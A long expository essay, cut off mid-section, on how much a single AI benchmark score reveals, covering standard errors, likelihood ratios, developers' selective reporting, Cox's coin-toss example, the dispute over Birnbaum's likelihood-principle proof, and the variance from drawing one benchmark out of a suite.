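# What one benchmark score shows when the test was drawn at random, and when the developer chose what to report

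## Scores, suites and three ways a test gets selected

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that represents some task or ability and that researchers share to compare models. Companies usually publish a page of benchmark scores when they release a language model. Buyers choose between models partly on those scores, and the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks in its rules for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

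There are hundreds of benchmarks, though, and most can be run in several ways, so any published page contains only a small part of what someone could have measured. What a reader can learn from one score depends partly on how the test was selected. It may have been drawn at random, or the developer may have chosen it after seeing how the model did.

### A launch table

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the announcement page for the model of that name, has forty rows of scores. Four of them are enough here. GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's previous model, and Claude Fable 5.1 is a model from Anthropic, a competitor.

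| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 96.0% | 94.6% | 93.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | – | 65.0% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 60.6% | 63.6% |
| SRE-Bench (taking software apart) | 88.0% | 55.9% | – |

An *item* is one question or task inside a benchmark, such as a single chemistry question in GPQA Diamond. The *set-up*, which engineers also call the harness, is everything around the model during the test: the software, tools, prompts, number of attempts and computing budget. It can change a score considerably. For example, Astra solved 88.0% of the SRE-Bench tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. On FrontierCode, OpenAI ran Astra with an added instruction to produce clean code that a maintainer could accept. According to a footnote to the table, nobody tuned this instruction for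 the test.

A *component* is anything a developer could run and report separately, whether one benchmark, one set of prompts or one set-up. SRE-Bench with one attempt and SRE-Bench with four attempts are two components, although they share every item. The *suite* is the full set of components from which the reported ones come, so it can be larger than the published table. OpenAI's suite would also include whatever else the company ran on Astra but did not report, and outsiders do not know how much that is.

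The dashes in the table raise the same difficulty, since a missing score may mean that nobody ran the test or that somebody ran it and didn't publish the result. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the developers of two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, give no score on GPQA Diamond, and the public record doesn't show whether anyone ran the test.

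### How far chance moves a score

Suppose a model gets 60% of a benchmark's items right. Another set of items of the same sort would have given a slightly different figure, and the *standard error* is the usual measure of how different. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets up the calculation by imagining that chance drew the items from a much larger pool that nobody has seen. Each item scores 1 or 0. If the model's accuracy over the whole pool is *p*, the variance of a single item's score is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent items divides that variance by *n*, and the square root brings it back to the scale of the score:

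$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In practice, the observed score takes the place of *p*. For a score of 60%, the formula gives √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points, on 1,000 items and 7.7 points on 40 items. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side, so it runs from 57% to 63% for the long test and from about 45% to 75% for the short one. A score of 60% on the short test is therefore consistent with a model that is right half the time and with one that is right 70% of the time.

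Comparisons between models are noisier still. If two models each have a standard error of 1.5 points and the errors are independent, the gap between them has a standard error of about 2.2 points. It is usually smaller if both models answered the same items and the analyst compares them item by item. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such comparisons, reports that a two-point gap often lies within the noise even on benchmarks of a few thousand items. Miller recommends printing the number of items and the standard error next to every score, but OpenAI's table has neither.

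The formula depends on two assumptions that often fail for real benchmarks. One is that the items are independent. The mathematics benchmark MGSM has 2,500 items, but these are 250 questions, each asked in ten languages, and a model that fails a question in French will probably fail it in German too. When Miller accounted for this using real model outputs, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. It roughly tripled on DROP, which asks many questions about each reading passage.

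The formula also assumes that the items were drawn at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 7.0% chose their items by random sampling alone, while 12.3% simply used whatever dataset was at hand. The formula covers only the variation that comes from a random draw. When items were chosen another way, it is often still useful to treat them as a sample from a larger pool, but that pool is somewhat fictional.

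### Likelihood

The standard error describes how much a score would vary if the model's ability stayed the same. *Likelihood* instead takes the observed result as fixed and gives its probability under each ability the model might have.

Say a model gets 24 items right out of 40, and there are two candidates for its true ability, 60% and 50%. The probability of exactly 24 right answers is the number of ways to pick 24 items from 40, times the probability of any one such pattern:

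$$\binom{40}{24}\,0.6^{24}\,0.4^{16} \approx 0.128 \qquad \binom{40}{24}\,0.5^{24}\,0.5^{16} \approx 0.057$$

The result is about 2.2 times as probable if the model's ability is 60% as it is if the ability is 50%, which is fairly weak evidence for 60%. With 600 right out of 1,000, the same percentage, the ratio passes 500 million. Neither ratio gives the odds that the model's ability is 60%, because those odds also depend on how plausible each ability was before the test.

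There are about 63 billion ways to pick 24 items from 40, but this number didn't affect the comparison because it multiplies both probabilities and cancels in their ratio. Any other factor in the probability of a result cancels in the same way if it doesn't depend on the model's ability.

### One score, three claims

People usually report a score as evidence for a statement about the model, called the *target claim*, and they can use the same score to argue for very different claims. If a model scores 60% on a benchmark of 1,000 mathematics problems, the target claim might be about its accuracy on those 1,000 problems, its average accuracy on the suite (all the benchmarks and set-ups from which this one came), or its ability at a wider kind of task, such as mathematical reasoning.

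The score is about the strongest evidence possible of the model's accuracy on the items themselves, because it counts how many the model got right. The only element of chance is that a language model may answer the same question differently on a second run.

*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this "benchmark accuracy" and separates it from "generalized accuracy", the accuracy the model would have across the broader universe of similar questions. Claims about generalized accuracy extend only to similar questions, but even they need a wider margin of error. When NIST compared models on GPQA Diamond, some pairs could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

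An example from Miller shows where the extra uncertainty comes from. The items vary evenly in difficulty, from ones the model never gets right to ones it always gets right. The variance of a single item's score is then 1/4, of which 1/6 comes from the model's inconsistency on a given item and 1/12 from which item was drawn. On a 40-item test, this gives a standard error of 6.5 points for accuracy on those 40 items and 7.9 points for accuracy on the pool. If every item is run many times, the error for the 40 items shrinks towards zero, but the error for the pool only falls towards 4.6 points, because rerunning the test adds no new items.

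One benchmark score is weaker evidence about the whole suite than about that benchmark. The *n* in the formula counts items, and a thousand items from one benchmark still sample only one benchmark. The standard error of 1.5 points therefore doesn't cover how well the model does on the other components. OpenAI's table groups GPQA Diamond, Terminal-Bench Science and Humanity's Last Exam under the heading "Academic", and Astra scores 96.0%, 64.6% and 57.2% on them. Any one of these scores, however precisely measured, would be a poor estimate of the average of the three.

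Adding more items also does little to show ability at a wider kind of task, because the doubt is about whether the items measure that ability. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The further a claim goes beyond that result, the more separate evidence it needs, so the claim that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert needs much more than the claim that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. The paper also warns against discarding the score because it fails to support the broader claim, since the score may still be good evidence for the narrower one.

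In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank the models similarly. BBQ, a test of social bias, was one that did badly. Its accuracy ranking resembled the ranking from reasoning benchmarks more than the ranking from other bias benchmarks. A typical BBQ item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage does not settle it. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons poorly. A high BBQ score can therefore accurately record performance on BBQ and still be poor evidence about bias. This is a problem because, as Desai and colleagues note, recent commercial releases often report no other bias benchmark.

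Their results on capability benchmarks are more mixed. Benchmarks for knowledge and for reasoning ranked the models in much the same order, so a single score of this kind gives some information about how a model compares with others in general, but less about the particular ability the benchmark is named for.

Coding allows a more direct check, because records of real work are public. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) followed developers who switched to a newer model and compared the code changes they proposed in the seven days before and after its release. The newer models scored higher on coding benchmarks, but the study found that projects did not accept a larger share of the changes. It offers two explanations: developers mostly hand over tasks that the older model could already do, or the benchmarks do not represent real work. The share of accepted changes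 is a crude measure of productivity, as the study acknowledges, and a week is a short period. The study gives no reason to doubt the benchmark scores themselves, but it did not find the improvement in real work that buyers probably care about most.

### How a test reaches the reader

All of this takes the reported component as given. That component could have been selected in broadly three ways.

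Someone can choose the component before anyone has seen a result, then publish the result whatever it is. Outside bodies sometimes do this. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports on a programme in which NIST scores every model the same way on the same datasets, which it keeps from the developers.

A test can also be selected at random. To save computing time, Desai and colleagues randomly drew 1,000 items from each benchmark that had more than 1,000. A random number generator could likewise choose a whole benchmark from a list of twenty.

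The developer can also choose what to report after seeing the results. OpenAI's table is a mild case, which OpenAI discloses in a note under the table. The scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort is a setting for how much work the model puts into an answer. If a model ran at several settings, the table shows its best score. OpenAI may or may not have also chosen which benchmarks to include after seeing the results. It did not drop every unflattering result, since the table includes benchmarks that Astra loses, such as Humanity's Last Exam.

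These routes can all produce the same published score, "24 out of 40". A model with a true ability of 50% gets 24 or more right on about 13% of such tests. If its developer runs five of them, each with fresh items, and publishes the best result, the chance that the published score is 24 or more rises to about 51%. The model is no better, and the marking is honest in both cases. The selected score is still an accurate record of the model's performance on those 40 items, but it is much weaker evidence of the model's ability, and a reader who sees only the published score cannot tell whether it was selected this way.

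Under the statistical *conditionality principle*, a score on a randomly chosen test means what it would have meant if that test had been the only one planned. When the developer chooses the test, the score's meaning depends largely on whether unpublished results influenced the choice. If the choice did not depend on those results, or on the model's unknown ability in any other way, the selection is *ignorable* and a reader can leave it out of the analysis.

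## Two measuring instruments and a coin toss

The best-known argument for the conditionality principle is an example that the statistician David Cox published in 1958. In its usual form, a researcher wants to measure an unknown quantity, θ, and tosses a fair coin to choose between two instruments, one imprecise and one precise. Each instrument's reading equals θ plus a random error, and she knows how large that error typically is. Suppose the toss leads her to use the imprecise instrument, and she knows this. She could judge her reading by the typical error of that instrument, or by the typical error of the whole procedure, averaged over both outcomes of the coin toss.

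Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, worked through the difference for a test of whether θ is zero or some larger value. By convention, such a test may raise a false alarm 5% of the time when θ is zero. The *conditional* test applies this 5% limit to each instrument separately, so the researcher declares θ to be above zero if her reading exceeds 1.64 times the standard deviation of the instrument she used.

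Another test does better on average. Cox supposed that θ, if not zero, would be about as large as the standard deviation of the imprecise instrument, and so many times that of the precise one. Measurements from the precise instrument can then distinguish the two possibilities almost perfectly, even with a strict threshold of 5 standard deviations, at which false alarms practically never happen. The test can therefore use a lax threshold of 1.28 standard deviations for the imprecise instrument, at which false alarms happen 10% of the time. The average false alarm rate is still 5%, and this *unconditional* test detects real effects more often.

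Cox accepted the unconditional test for someone who only wants a rule with good long-run properties, though he doubted that those properties were sensible to want here. For someone asking what the data in hand show, he thought it "surely no good". A reading of 1.4 standard deviations on the imprecise instrument would count as significant only because the researcher might have used a better instrument, even though she knows she used the imprecise one.

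### A long test or a short one

*Allan Birnbaum's Conception of Statistical Evidence* (Giere, 1977) explains the same idea with two experiments that differ only in sample size, an example that applies directly to benchmarks. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a model takes a test of 1,000 items or one of 40. Both tests are random samples from the same pool of items, so they measure the same skill, and the model's true accuracy on the pool is 60%. The standard errors are then 1.5 and 7.7 percentage points, as in the earlier calculation.

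A developer might want a single margin of error, *w*, that is right 95% of the time for the procedure as a whole. If *Z* is a standard normal variable, *w* has to satisfy

$$\tfrac12\,P\!\left(|Z|\le \tfrac{w}{1.55}\right)+\tfrac12\,P\!\left(|Z|\le \tfrac{w}{7.75}\right)=0.95$$

For any margin above about six points, the long test's probability is practically 1, so the short test's probability only needs to be 0.90. This gives *w* = 1.645 × 7.75, or about 12.7 points. The alternative is to compute a separate margin for each test.

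| Test the coin picks | One margin for both | A margin for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | ±12.7 points, right almost always | ±3.0 points, right 95% of the time |
| 40 items | ±12.7 points, right about 90% of the time | ±15.2 points, right 95% of the time |
| Average over the toss | right 95% of the time | right 95% of the time |

(These figures treat the scores as normally distributed. A score on 40 items moves in steps of 2.5 points, which shifts the exact coverage a little.)

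Both columns describe the procedure accurately, but a reader who knows which test the model took should use the separate margins, because the ±12.7-point margin has 95% confidence only when averaged over the coin toss. If the model took the short test, with 40 items, intervals of that width miss the true accuracy about one time in ten, so the claim of 95% confidence is false. If it took the long test, the margin is too wide. It gives a range of 47% to 73% for a score of 60%, when the 1,000 items have narrowed the range to between 57% and 63%.

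A reader who doesn't know which test the model took can't do this. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo points out that the principle applies only once we know which experiment produced the result. For a reader who sees only a score of 60% and knows that a coin picked the test, the 12.7-point margin is a reasonable description. This is another reason to print the number of items next to the score, as Miller recommends.

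The likelihood gives the same answer with less work. The coin toss only multiplies the probability of each result by one half, whatever the model's ability, so this factor cancels in the likelihood ratio. Cox noted that methods based only on likelihood ratios avoid his problem for this reason.

### Ancillary quantities

A quantity is *ancillary* if its probability distribution doesn't depend on the unknown we are trying to estimate. The coin toss is ancillary because it picks the short test half the time whether the model's true accuracy is 60% or 20%. The number of items is ancillary too, since the coin determines it. The score is not ancillary, because a better model tends to score higher.

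The number of items can easily lose this status. Suppose the tester stops as soon as the model has made 16 mistakes. A strong model will then answer more items than a weak one, so the length of the test is evidence about ability. The coin argument also doesn't apply to a test that the developer picks after seeing the scores, because the choice depends on the results.

The statistician R. A. Fisher introduced the idea of an ancillary quantity. Cox used it to decide which hypothetical repetitions matter when we calculate an error rate. He wanted the repetitions to match the actual observation in every respect that gives no information about the unknown. The choice of instrument gives no information about θ, so we should compare the researcher's reading only with other readings from the same instrument.

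Allan Birnbaum, an American statistician, turned this into a formal principle in 1962. He wrote Ev(*E*, *x*) for the evidential meaning of getting result *x* from experiment *E*, and left open whether that meaning would take the form of an interval, a probability or something else. Let *E* be a mixture experiment, in which a chance device first picks one of the component experiments *E*₁ and *E*₂. Its result is a pair (*j*, *x*), where *j* records which component ran. In the notation of Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, the principle is

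$$\mathrm{Ev}\big(E,(j,x)\big)=\mathrm{Ev}(E_j,x)$$

If *E*₂ is the 40-item test and the coin toss selects it, 24 right answers mean exactly what they would have meant if nobody had considered the long test.

Peña and Berger distinguish a weak version of the principle, which applies when a fair coin picks between two experiments, from a strong version, which applies to any ancillary quantity. Under the strong version, we should treat any ancillary part of the data as though a coin had picked it. Birnbaum's wording was also broad, covering any experiment *mathematically equivalent* to a mixture, and much of the later dispute is about that breadth.

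*Seeing the wood for the trees*, Barker's essay on statistical methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees, uses simple thought-experiments to compare the main schools of statistics. A thought-experiment with a die is useful here. Suppose a researcher has a favourite hypothesis and could run any of six experiments. She might be tempted, perhaps without noticing, to run the one most likely to support it, so she rolls a die to choose, gets a three, and runs experiment three. The roll was a sensible precaution against her own bias, but it has no place in the analysis. She calculates her margin of error from the design of experiment three alone, ignoring the five experiments she didn't run and the one-in-six chance of running this one.

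The die was still necessary, because using it lets her leave the selection out of her analysis. If she had picked experiment three on a hunch about how it would turn out, the same calculation would depend on an assumption about her hunch.

### What conditioning costs

Cox acknowledged that the conditional test, which he recommended, detects fewer real effects on average. We can put numbers on his example by taking θ to be exactly one standard deviation of the imprecise instrument, and the other instrument to be precise enough to detect θ almost every time. On the imprecise instrument, the conditional test detects θ 26% of the time and the unconditional test 39%. Averaged over the coin toss, the detection rates are 63% for the conditional test and 69% for the unconditional test.

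The same thing can happen with benchmark intervals. The separate margins of 3.0 and 15.2 points average 9.1 points. An evaluator who only needs to be right 95% of the time on average over the coin toss could instead report ±3.8 points for the long test and ±13.3 for the short one, which lowers the average margin to about 8.6. The reduction comes from the short test, whose interval would then be right only about 91% of the time.

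Peña and Berger, who defend Birnbaum's theorem, describe a case where the long-run average is what matters. A factory checks whether a production line has drifted out of adjustment, using an old gauge or a new one depending on which is free that day. Shutting the line down is expensive, and the company has calculated that its overall false alarm rate should be 5%. Because it will run this check for years, a conditional test would lose it money.

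The paper gives the power of the two tests (their chance of detecting a real drift) as 0.646 and 0.694. These figures don't match the gauges it describes. With standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.05 and a drift of 0.1, both tests would have a power of about 0.45. Some power is lost, but the loss is noticeable only when one gauge is far more precise than the other, as in Cox's example.

So the choice depends on how the score will be used. An organisation that will run thousands of evaluations and act on each by a fixed rule might reasonably optimise the average. Someone reading one score to learn about one model has no use for that average and should accept the wider interval on the short test.

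### Birnbaum's theorem

Most statisticians find Cox's example persuasive. Birnbaum's 1962 paper caused a stir because he seemed to prove that anyone persuaded by the example must accept a much more radical conclusion. His proof needs one more principle, about *sufficient* summaries of the data.

A summary is sufficient if, once the summary is known, the details it leaves out have the same probabilities whatever the unknown is. On a 40-item test, the number of right answers is sufficient if every item comes independently from the same pool. If the model got 24 right, all of the roughly 63 billion possible patterns of right and wrong answers are equally probable, whether the model is good or bad. Under the *sufficiency principle*, which hardly anyone disputes, two results of the same experiment with the same sufficient summary are the same evidence.

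Under the *likelihood principle*, the radical one, two results give the same evidence about an unknown whenever their likelihoods are proportional, even if they come from different experiments.

To see what this involves, compare two ways of testing a model. A *fixed test* has exactly 40 items, and the model gets 24 right. A *stopping test* continues until the model has made 16 mistakes, and the 16th mistake happens to come on item 40. The model has again got 24 right and 16 wrong. If its true accuracy is *p*, the likelihoods are

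$$\text{fixed: }\binom{40}{24}p^{24}(1-p)^{16}\qquad\text{stopping: }\binom{39}{24}p^{24}(1-p)^{16}$$

The stopping test has a smaller coefficient because its last answer had to be wrong, which leaves only 39 places for the right ones. Its likelihood is exactly 0.4 times the other test's at every value of *p*, so under the likelihood principle the two results are the same evidence about the model.

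In *frequentist* statistics, a method is judged by how often it would go wrong over repeated use, and the two tests give different results. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the observed one if the model were right only half the time. It is 13.4% for the fixed test and 10.0% for the stopping test. The values differ because the calculation includes results that could have happened but didn't, and those aren't the same for the two tests.

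Birnbaum's argument that they must nonetheless be the same evidence runs as follows:

1. Imagine a larger experiment, *E*\*, in which a fair coin picks either the fixed test or the stopping test. Nobody needs to have tossed such a coin.
2. Summarise the results of *E*\* by recording each one in full, with one exception: "24 right on the fixed test" and "16th mistake on item 40 of the stopping test" share a single entry. This summary is sufficient. If we know only that one of these two results occurred, the probability that it came from the fixed test is 1/(1 + 0.4), or 5/7, whatever the model's accuracy.
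3. By the sufficiency principle, the two results are therefore the same evidence when they come from *E*\*.
4. By the conditionality principle, the fixed-test result means the same whether it comes from *E*\* or from the fixed test on its own. This is equally true of the stopping-test result.
5. The fixed-test result and the stopping-test result are therefore the same evidence on their own.

If we write *E*₁ and *x*₁ for the fixed test and its result, and *E*₂ and *x*₂ for the stopping test and its result, the argument is a chain of three equalities:

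$$\mathrm{Ev}(E_1,x_1)=\mathrm{Ev}(E^*,(1,x_1))=\mathrm{Ev}(E^*,(2,x_2))=\mathrm{Ev}(E_2,x_2)$$

The outer two come from conditionality and the middle one from sufficiency. The argument requires only that the tests' likelihoods be proportional, so it works for any such pair. Conversely, anyone who accepts the likelihood principle must accept both conditionality and sufficiency.

The likelihood principle is a problem for frequentists because p-values, confidence intervals and standard errors all depend on results that might have occurred but didn't. Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, gives an example. A researcher keeps collecting observations until their average is 1.96 standard errors above zero, then stops and announces a significant result. She is certain to get there eventually, even if the true average is zero. Suppose it takes her 169 observations.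 Under the likelihood principle, her result is exactly as strong evidence as the same average from a sample size fixed at 169 beforehand. Cox thought this was enough to refute the principle, while its defenders blame the practice of measuring evidence by significance.

### The dispute over the proof

By 1970 Birnbaum had rejected both the likelihood principle and his own version of conditionality, because he wanted a concept of evidence that limits how often we reach seriously misleading conclusions, and likelihood alone doesn't do that. In a 1975 passage that Mayo quotes, he blamed his unqualified version of conditionality for leading him to "the monster of the likelihood axiom".

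Durbin (1970) proposed a narrower principle, that we should condition on which experiment ran only if we can still identify it from the most compressed sufficient summary of the data. Birnbaum's proof then fails, because the summary in step 2 is designed to omit which test produced the result, and step 4 brings that information back. Cox's 1958 definition already included this restriction, because it required an ancillary quantity to be part of the most compressed sufficient summary.

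Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, objected to the chain in step 5. He treated each principle as a list of pairs of results that count as equivalent, and pointed out that such lists don't always chain together. For example, 4 and 6 have a common factor, and so do 6 and 9, but 4 and 9 don't. The conditionality principle directly links a result from *E*\* to a result from one test, but never results from two separate tests. Evans saw no reason why a frequentist who accepts the direct links must accept every indirect one. In his view, Birnbaum's theorem needs that requirement as an extra premise, which is hard to justify. He also showed that this premise and the strong version of conditionality together make the sufficiency principle unnecessary.

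Mayo objects that the proof applies two conflicting instructions to the same result. To treat the two results as equivalent in step 3, a frequentist has to assess them over the whole of *E*\*, averaging across both tests. In the example, that gives both results a p-value of 11.7%, halfway between 13.4% and 10.0%. But under conditionality, she should not average, and should use 13.4% if she ran the fixed test and 10.0% if she ran the stopping test. Mayo argues that a frequentist can accept both principles as general rules and still give the two results different p-values, as long as she doesn't follow both instructions at once.

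Peña and Berger reply to both Evans and Mayo. Birnbaum wrote Ev as a function, which gives each result one evidential meaning. If *a*, *b* and *c* are values of a function, and *a* equals *b* and *b* equals *c*, then *a* equals *c*, so Birnbaum's setup already includes Evans's extra premise. They add that the weak version of conditionality, about a fair coin, is enough when combined with sufficiency. They also argue that Mayo has changed the sufficiency principle. Birnbaum's version concerns the conclusion we finally draw, while hers concerns the output of a calculation that we might then decline to use. Someone who reports 13.4% for one result and 10.0% for the other violates Birnbaum's version. Dawid (2014), discussing Mayo's paper, also calls the theorem logically sound and accuses her of confusing Birnbaum's conditionality principle with Cox's weaker one.

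In 2014, Greg Gandenberger published a new proof of the likelihood principle, designed to get around attempts to restrict Birnbaum's premises. He also defended Birnbaum's original proof against the charge of fallacy, but warned against treating either proof as an argument for abandoning frequentist methods.

I think the defenders are right about the logic. If we assume a single function Ev that obeys both principles everywhere, the likelihood principle follows. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, have since checked a version of the theorem, along with counterparts of all ten of Evans's numbered results, using Lean, software that verifies proofs mechanically. As they note, whether we should represent evidence by such a function remains open. On this the critics have a good case, since nothing in the two-instruments example requires it.

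### Two ancillaries for one result

The strong version of conditionality has a separate problem, which is that a single result can contain more than one ancillary quantity. Evans gives a small example. The unknown θ is either 1 or 2, and the result is a pair of digits with these probabilities:

| Result | (1,1) | (1,2) | (2,1) | (2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If θ = 1 | 2/12 | 2/12 | 4/12 | 4/12 |
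| If θ = 2 | 1/12 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 3/12 |

Under either value of θ, the first digit is 1 with probability 4/12 and the second is 1 with probability 6/12, so each digit is ancillary on its own. The pair is not ancillary, because it is the whole result and its probabilities depend on θ.

Suppose we observe (1,1). This is twice as probable if θ is 1, so we estimate that θ is 1. We might measure the estimate's reliability by how often this method is right when θ is 1. It is right half the time among results whose first digit is 1, and a third of the time among results whose second digit is 1. The strong version requires us to condition on an ancillary quantity but doesn't specify which one, and the choice changes the stated reliability. The likelihood ratio is 2 in both cases, so the problem doesn't arise for someone who relies on likelihood alone.

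According to Peña and Berger, nobody has found a rule that picks the right ancillary quantity in every problem. Durbin's restriction doesn't settle the choice, because several candidates can satisfy it. Evans and Frangakis (2022), in *On Resolving Problems with Conditionality and Its Implications for Characterizing Statistical Evidence*, propose to rely only on *stable* ancillaries, which remain ancillary when the distribution of another one changes. Neither digit in the example is stable. If we raise the chance that the first digit is 1 from a third to a half and keep the rest of the model the same, the second digit is 1 with probability 1/2 when θ is 1 and 7/16 when θ is 2, so it is no longer ancillary. It was ancillary only by a numerical coincidence, whereas a coin that picks a test is ancillary whether it is fair or biased.

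*Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) finds conditioning compelling in Cox's example, but argues that extending the principle to problems where only part of the unknown is of interest can fail badly. In medical trials, the extended principle would force analysts to disregard the randomisation that their standard methods depend on.

### Conditioning without the likelihood principle

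None of these difficulties affects the coin that picks between 1,000 items and 40. Somebody actually tossed it, the reader knows how it landed, and there is no rival ancillary. A result on 40 items never has a likelihood proportional to that of a result on 1,000, so even the most compressed sufficient summary shows which test the model took. The coin therefore passes Durbin's test, and the step in Birnbaum's proof that merges two results does not apply.

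A frequentist can therefore use the 15.2-point margin for the short test and still hold that the fixed test and the stopping test provide different evidence. To be consistent, she has to give up the sufficiency principle in Birnbaum's unrestricted form. She can first condition on the test the model took, then summarise the answers within that test, without merging results from different tests. Peña and Berger would count this as a violation of sufficiency, but it is mild, since she still treats every pattern of 24 right answers on the 40-item test as the same evidence.

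Those who do accept the likelihood principle reach the same view of the coin more directly, because its probability cancels when they compare the likelihoods of different abilities. So do *Bayesians*, who combine the likelihood with a prior judgement of how plausible each ability was. They may express their uncertainty differently from the frequentist, but all of them base it on the 40 items the model answered and ignore the 1,000 it might have been given.

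## One benchmark drawn at random from a suite

Choosing between a long and a short test of the same skill by coin flip affects only how precise the result is. Drawing a whole benchmark at random also affects what the result measures, because a model can do well on one benchmark and badly on another.

A model's *true score* on a benchmark is the accuracy it would have over the whole pool of items that the benchmark's questions came from. Suppose a suite has five benchmarks, and a model's true scores on them are 90, 80, 70, 60 and 30, with a mean of 66. An evaluator who can run only one benchmark picks it at random, with equal probability, and tests the model on 400 of its items. The subjects below are only names for the benchmarks.

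| Benchmark | True score | Standard error on 400 items | Distance from the suite mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 90 | 1.5 | +24 |
| Mathematics | 80 | 2.0 | +14 |
| Coding | 70 | 2.3 | +4 |
| Law | 60 | 2.4 | −6 |
| Images | 30 | 2.3 | −36 |

If she draws mathematics, her score will probably be within four points of 80. That is good evidence about mathematics, but it overestimates the suite mean by about 14 points, however many mathematics items she uses.

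### Between-component variance

The *between-component variance* measures how much a model's true score differs from one component of a suite to another. It is the average squared distance from the suite mean:

$$\sigma_B^2=\frac{24^2+14^2+4^2+(-6)^2+(-36)^2}{5}=\frac{2120}{5}=424$$

The square root of the variance is 20.6 points. Because every benchmark is equally likely to be drawn, this is also the standard deviation of a single draw around the suite mean. The image benchmark accounts for more than half of the variance. Without it, the mean would be 75 and the standard deviation 11.2.

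The score she observes also depends on which items the benchmark happens to contain. The average of the five squared standard errors is 4.55. Adding this to the variance between benchmarks gives about 428.6, so the overall standard deviation is 20.7 points. The items account for only about 1% of the variance, so "±2 points" beside a claim about the whole suite understates the uncertainty by a factor of about ten.

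The five scores are invented, but their spread isn't unusual. GPT-6 Astra's three scores under OpenAI's "Academic" heading have a standard deviation of 16.8 points by the same formula. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani et al., 2021) argues that the apparent ranking of machine-learning methods can depend on which benchmark tasks researchers happen to use.

### Drawing more than one

If the evaluator draws *k* different benchmarks from a suite of *K* and averages their true scores, the variance of that average around the suite mean is

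$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{k}\cdot\frac{K-k}{K-1}$$

Dividing by *k* is the usual effect of averaging. The second fraction shrinks as she runs more benchmarks, because fewer scores remain unknown, and it reaches zero once she has run them all.

| Benchmarks drawn | Standard deviation from the draw | With item noise included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
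| 5 | 0 | 1.0 |

In a suite of several hundred benchmarks, the second fraction stays close to 1, so she would need about 17 benchmarks to bring the standard deviation down to 5 points. The zero in the last row applies only to a claim about these five benchmarks. If we treat them as a random sample of a wider kind of task, their mean still has a standard error of about 10 points.

The table assumes 400 items per benchmark. If she could use only 400 items in total, she could put 80 into each of the five benchmarks. Her average would then estimate the suite mean with a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 20.7 if all 400 items came from one benchmark. Her estimate for each benchmark would be less precise, and setting up five benchmarks takes more work than setting up one, but spreading the items is much better for a claim about the suite.

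She also has to estimate the between-component variance. One score contains no information about it, and two scores give a very rough estimate. If she draws mathematics and coding, which are ten points apart, the standard formula gives her average a standard error of 3.9 points. If she draws science and images, it gives 23.2. The correct figure for two benchmarks is 12.6.

### What the draw does and doesn't add

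This seems to conflict with the conditionality principle, under which an evaluator who draws mathematics should ignore the one-in-five chance of drawing it. If the evaluator ignores that chance, it is hard to see where an error of 20.6 points could come from.

The conflict disappears once we separate the claims that the score could support. For a claim about mathematics, the one-in-five chance cancels, as the coin toss did, so the standard error is 2.0 points.

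A claim about the suite also involves four benchmarks that she didn't run. Leaving item noise aside, the suite mean is the sum of 80 and the four unknown scores, divided by five. Without further assumptions, her result implies only that this mean is between 16, if all four scores were zero, and 96, if all four were 100. She would know just as little about the other four if she had chosen mathematics deliberately instead of drawing it at random.

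It is still unclear what the 20.6 describes, because it averages over five possible draws and she knows which one occurred. Given that mathematics came up, her estimate is 14 points too high, although she doesn't know that, and repeating the mathematics test would not reduce the error.

One way to get a figure that respects the actual draw is to assume a relationship between the benchmarks. Suppose she regards the five true scores as independent draws from one distribution, with a variance of 530 (the 2,120 above divided by 4, the usual estimate of a wider distribution's variance from five values). The error in using the mathematics score for the suite mean is four fifths of the gap between mathematics and the average of the other four. Its variance is

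$$\left(\tfrac45\right)^2\left(530+\tfrac{530}{4}\right)=424$$

which gives 20.6 points again. This time the calculation holds the draw fixed, and the uncertainty comes from not knowing how the other four scores compare with the one she has. It depends on the benchmarks being interchangeable as far as she knows. If she knows that models usually do better on mathematics than on images, the assumption is false and she should expect the suite mean to be below 80.

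### The survey-sampling dispute

Survey statisticians argued over this choice for decades, because they also have to generalize from a few districts or households to a whole country. *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling* (Brewer, 2014) describes both sides.

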